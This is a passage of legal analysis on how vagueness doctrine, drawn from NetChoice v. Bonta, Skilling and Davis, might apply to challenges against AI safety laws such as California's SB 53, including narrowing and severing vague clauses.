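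In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided on 12 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit kept five provisions blocked because they were probably vague. One barred a business from using a child's personal information in a way it "knows, or has reason to know, is materially detrimental" to a child's health or "well-being". Three others restricted profiling children and collecting or reusing their data, except for a compelling reason in "the best interests of children". The fifth concerned "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users into choices such as giving up their privacy.

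California said that "materially detrimental" had a plain meaning, and gave examples such as using a child's data to connect them with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The judges considered these extreme cases, and the law gave no guidance on whether the term also covered the harms they asked about, such as sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. The law also referred to harm to "a child", so a business with millions of young users might be liable because one of them reacted badly.

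The state also argued that "best interests" should take its meaning from family law, where judges use the phrase to decide child custody. The Ninth Circuit rejected the comparison because a family judge hears evidence about a particular child, whereas a business had to decide in advance what was good for every child who might use its service.

The Ninth Circuit also said that requiring a business to know, or have reason to know, of the harm could not cure the vagueness when it was unclear what counted as harm.

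The disputed words concerned what counts as harm and how much harm is enough, not how likely the harm was. An AI law that clearly defines harm is therefore easier to defend. If the Design Code had prohibited uses of data that create a material risk of a child's death, there would have been no question about whether hurt feelings count as harm. The remaining uncertainty would have been how large the risk had to be, as it is under SB 53.

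The ruling on "best interests" is more useful to a critic of AI laws. "Unreasonable risk" is familiar from negligence cases, where a jury usually judges one accident after the fact. A release ban would borrow the phrase and make a developer apply it in advance to everyone who might use its model. A critic could say that the Ninth Circuit rejected this kind of borrowing. The state could answer that negligence law also tells people how to behave before an accident, and that car designers already have to consider every likely driver. That answer is fair for cars, because engineers have crash records, but it is less convincing for a new AI model.

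One challenged provision did use a risk standard. It requires businesses to estimate how old their young users are, with a level of certainty "appropriate to the risks" of the way they handle data. In *Netchoice v. AG California* (2025), a Northern District of California judge blocked the provision on free-speech grounds but found that the vagueness challenge would probably fail. The Ninth Circuit then lifted the block because NetChoice had not shown that the provision violated the First Amendment. The trial judge's vagueness finding modestly supports risk-based duties. A business that doesn't want to judge the risks can give every user the protections meant for children, much as an AI developer can report an incident when in doubt.

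The decision also bears on the dispute about facial challenges. NetChoice argued that the whole law violated the First Amendment because of how it defined the businesses it covered. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because NetChoice had focused on companies that publish content and had not shown how the law applied to the other covered businesses, which might include Lyft, Venmo and Ticketmaster. But the court did not require a similar showing for the vagueness claims. It accepted them even though the state had named some uses of data that would plainly be harmful, and it did not ask whether any NetChoice member used data in those ways.

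A developer suing in California would therefore cite this decision, while the state would cite *Kashem*. The two decisions may be consistent. The men on the No Fly List had challenged the criteria as applied to themselves and lost, whereas nobody had yet accused a NetChoice member of breaking the Design Code. The Ninth Circuit also stressed that courts must be stricter when a vague law affects speech.

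The case has gone back to the trial court. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) lists several duties that the state is no longer barred from enforcing, including age estimation and high default privacy settings. An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling still blocks a requirement to assess and reduce risks to children before offering a new product. The court based that ruling on free speech, though it also called the duty to give an opinion on "material detriment to children" vague and onerous. AI developers who challenge duties to publish risk assessments may find the speech argument more useful than the vagueness one.

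None of these lawsuits challenges SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, and their rulings do not settle whether "catastrophic risk" is too vague. The most relevant ruling, on age estimation, came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case.

### Narrowing a clause or removing it

A court that finds part of an AI law too vague can sometimes give the unclear words a narrower meaning instead of striking down the whole law. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), former Enron chief executive Jeffrey Skilling challenged a federal law against schemes to deprive people of "the intangible right of honest services". Read literally, the phrase might cover an employee who lies to get a day off. The Supreme Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks, which most of the earlier prosecutions had involved. Justice Scalia, joined in this by Justices Thomas and Kennedy, would have held the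 law vague, and he accused the majority of inventing a new crime instead of interpreting the old one.

*Skilling* is consistent with the Court's refusal to repair the residual clause in *Davis*. The Court narrowed the fraud law in *Skilling*, whereas the government's reading in *Davis* would have covered some people for the first time. But narrowing worked in *Skilling* because decades of prosecutions had shown which cases were central. A court interpreting a new AI law would have no such history and would need to find a limit in the text.

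SB 53's deadline for reporting deception runs from when a developer discovers the incident. A court could hold that a developer has not discovered a reportable incident until it has facts that would lead a careful company to conclude that catastrophic risk had materially increased. That reading would bring California closer to New York and Illinois, which already use "reasonable belief". It would protect a company that investigated and honestly thought the episode was trivial, if that conclusion was reasonable. The law still would not specify how large an increase is material.

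The Design Code case shows that a new definition does not always help. California proposed reading "materially detrimental" to cover any significant damage to a child's body, mind or "overall condition of health and happiness". Those words are also general, and a business still would not have known whether lost sleep counted.

The effect of a narrower reading also depends on who adopts it. A federal court can read a state law narrowly if the text reasonably allows it, but it cannot rewrite the law, and state courts may later disagree. The California Supreme Court can give a reading that binds everyone, and a federal appeals court can ask it to do so. A promise by the attorney general to enforce the law narrowly is less reliable, because a successor could abandon it.

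If no acceptable reading exists, a court can sever the vague part and leave the rest in force. State law decides when this is possible. The Ninth Circuit explained that California requires an invalid provision to be separable in three ways:

- **Grammatically:** the remaining text still makes sense without it.
- **Functionally:** the remaining provisions can still operate.
- **Volitionally:** the legislature would have adopted the rest if it had known that this part would fail.

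The parties in the Design Code case disagreed only about what the legislature would have wanted. The law had given businesses 90 days to correct a violation before the state could sue, but the courts had blocked that provision because its wording depended on the invalid duty to assess risks. The trial judge thought the legislature would not have passed the law without the 90-day period, since legislators had approved the bill only after adding it. The Ninth Circuit was not convinced, because legislators had changed other parts of the bill at the same time. It said the question was whether they would have preferred the remaining law to no law at all, and sent the issue back for more evidence.

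SB 53's clause on deceptive models would probably be easy to remove under this test. It is one item in a list of reportable incidents, and developers could still report the others. The legislature would presumably rather have had a law with the remaining incidents, safety frameworks and whistleblower protections than no law.

Removing the definition of catastrophic risk would do much more damage, because the duties to publish frameworks and assessments and the ban on false statements depend on it. A court that found "foreseeable and material" too vague might try to delete only those words, but then any risk of a listed disaster, however small, would count as catastrophic. That would widen the law. The Supreme Court refused to widen a statute in *Davis*, although a California court interpreting a civil statute might have more freedom to do so.
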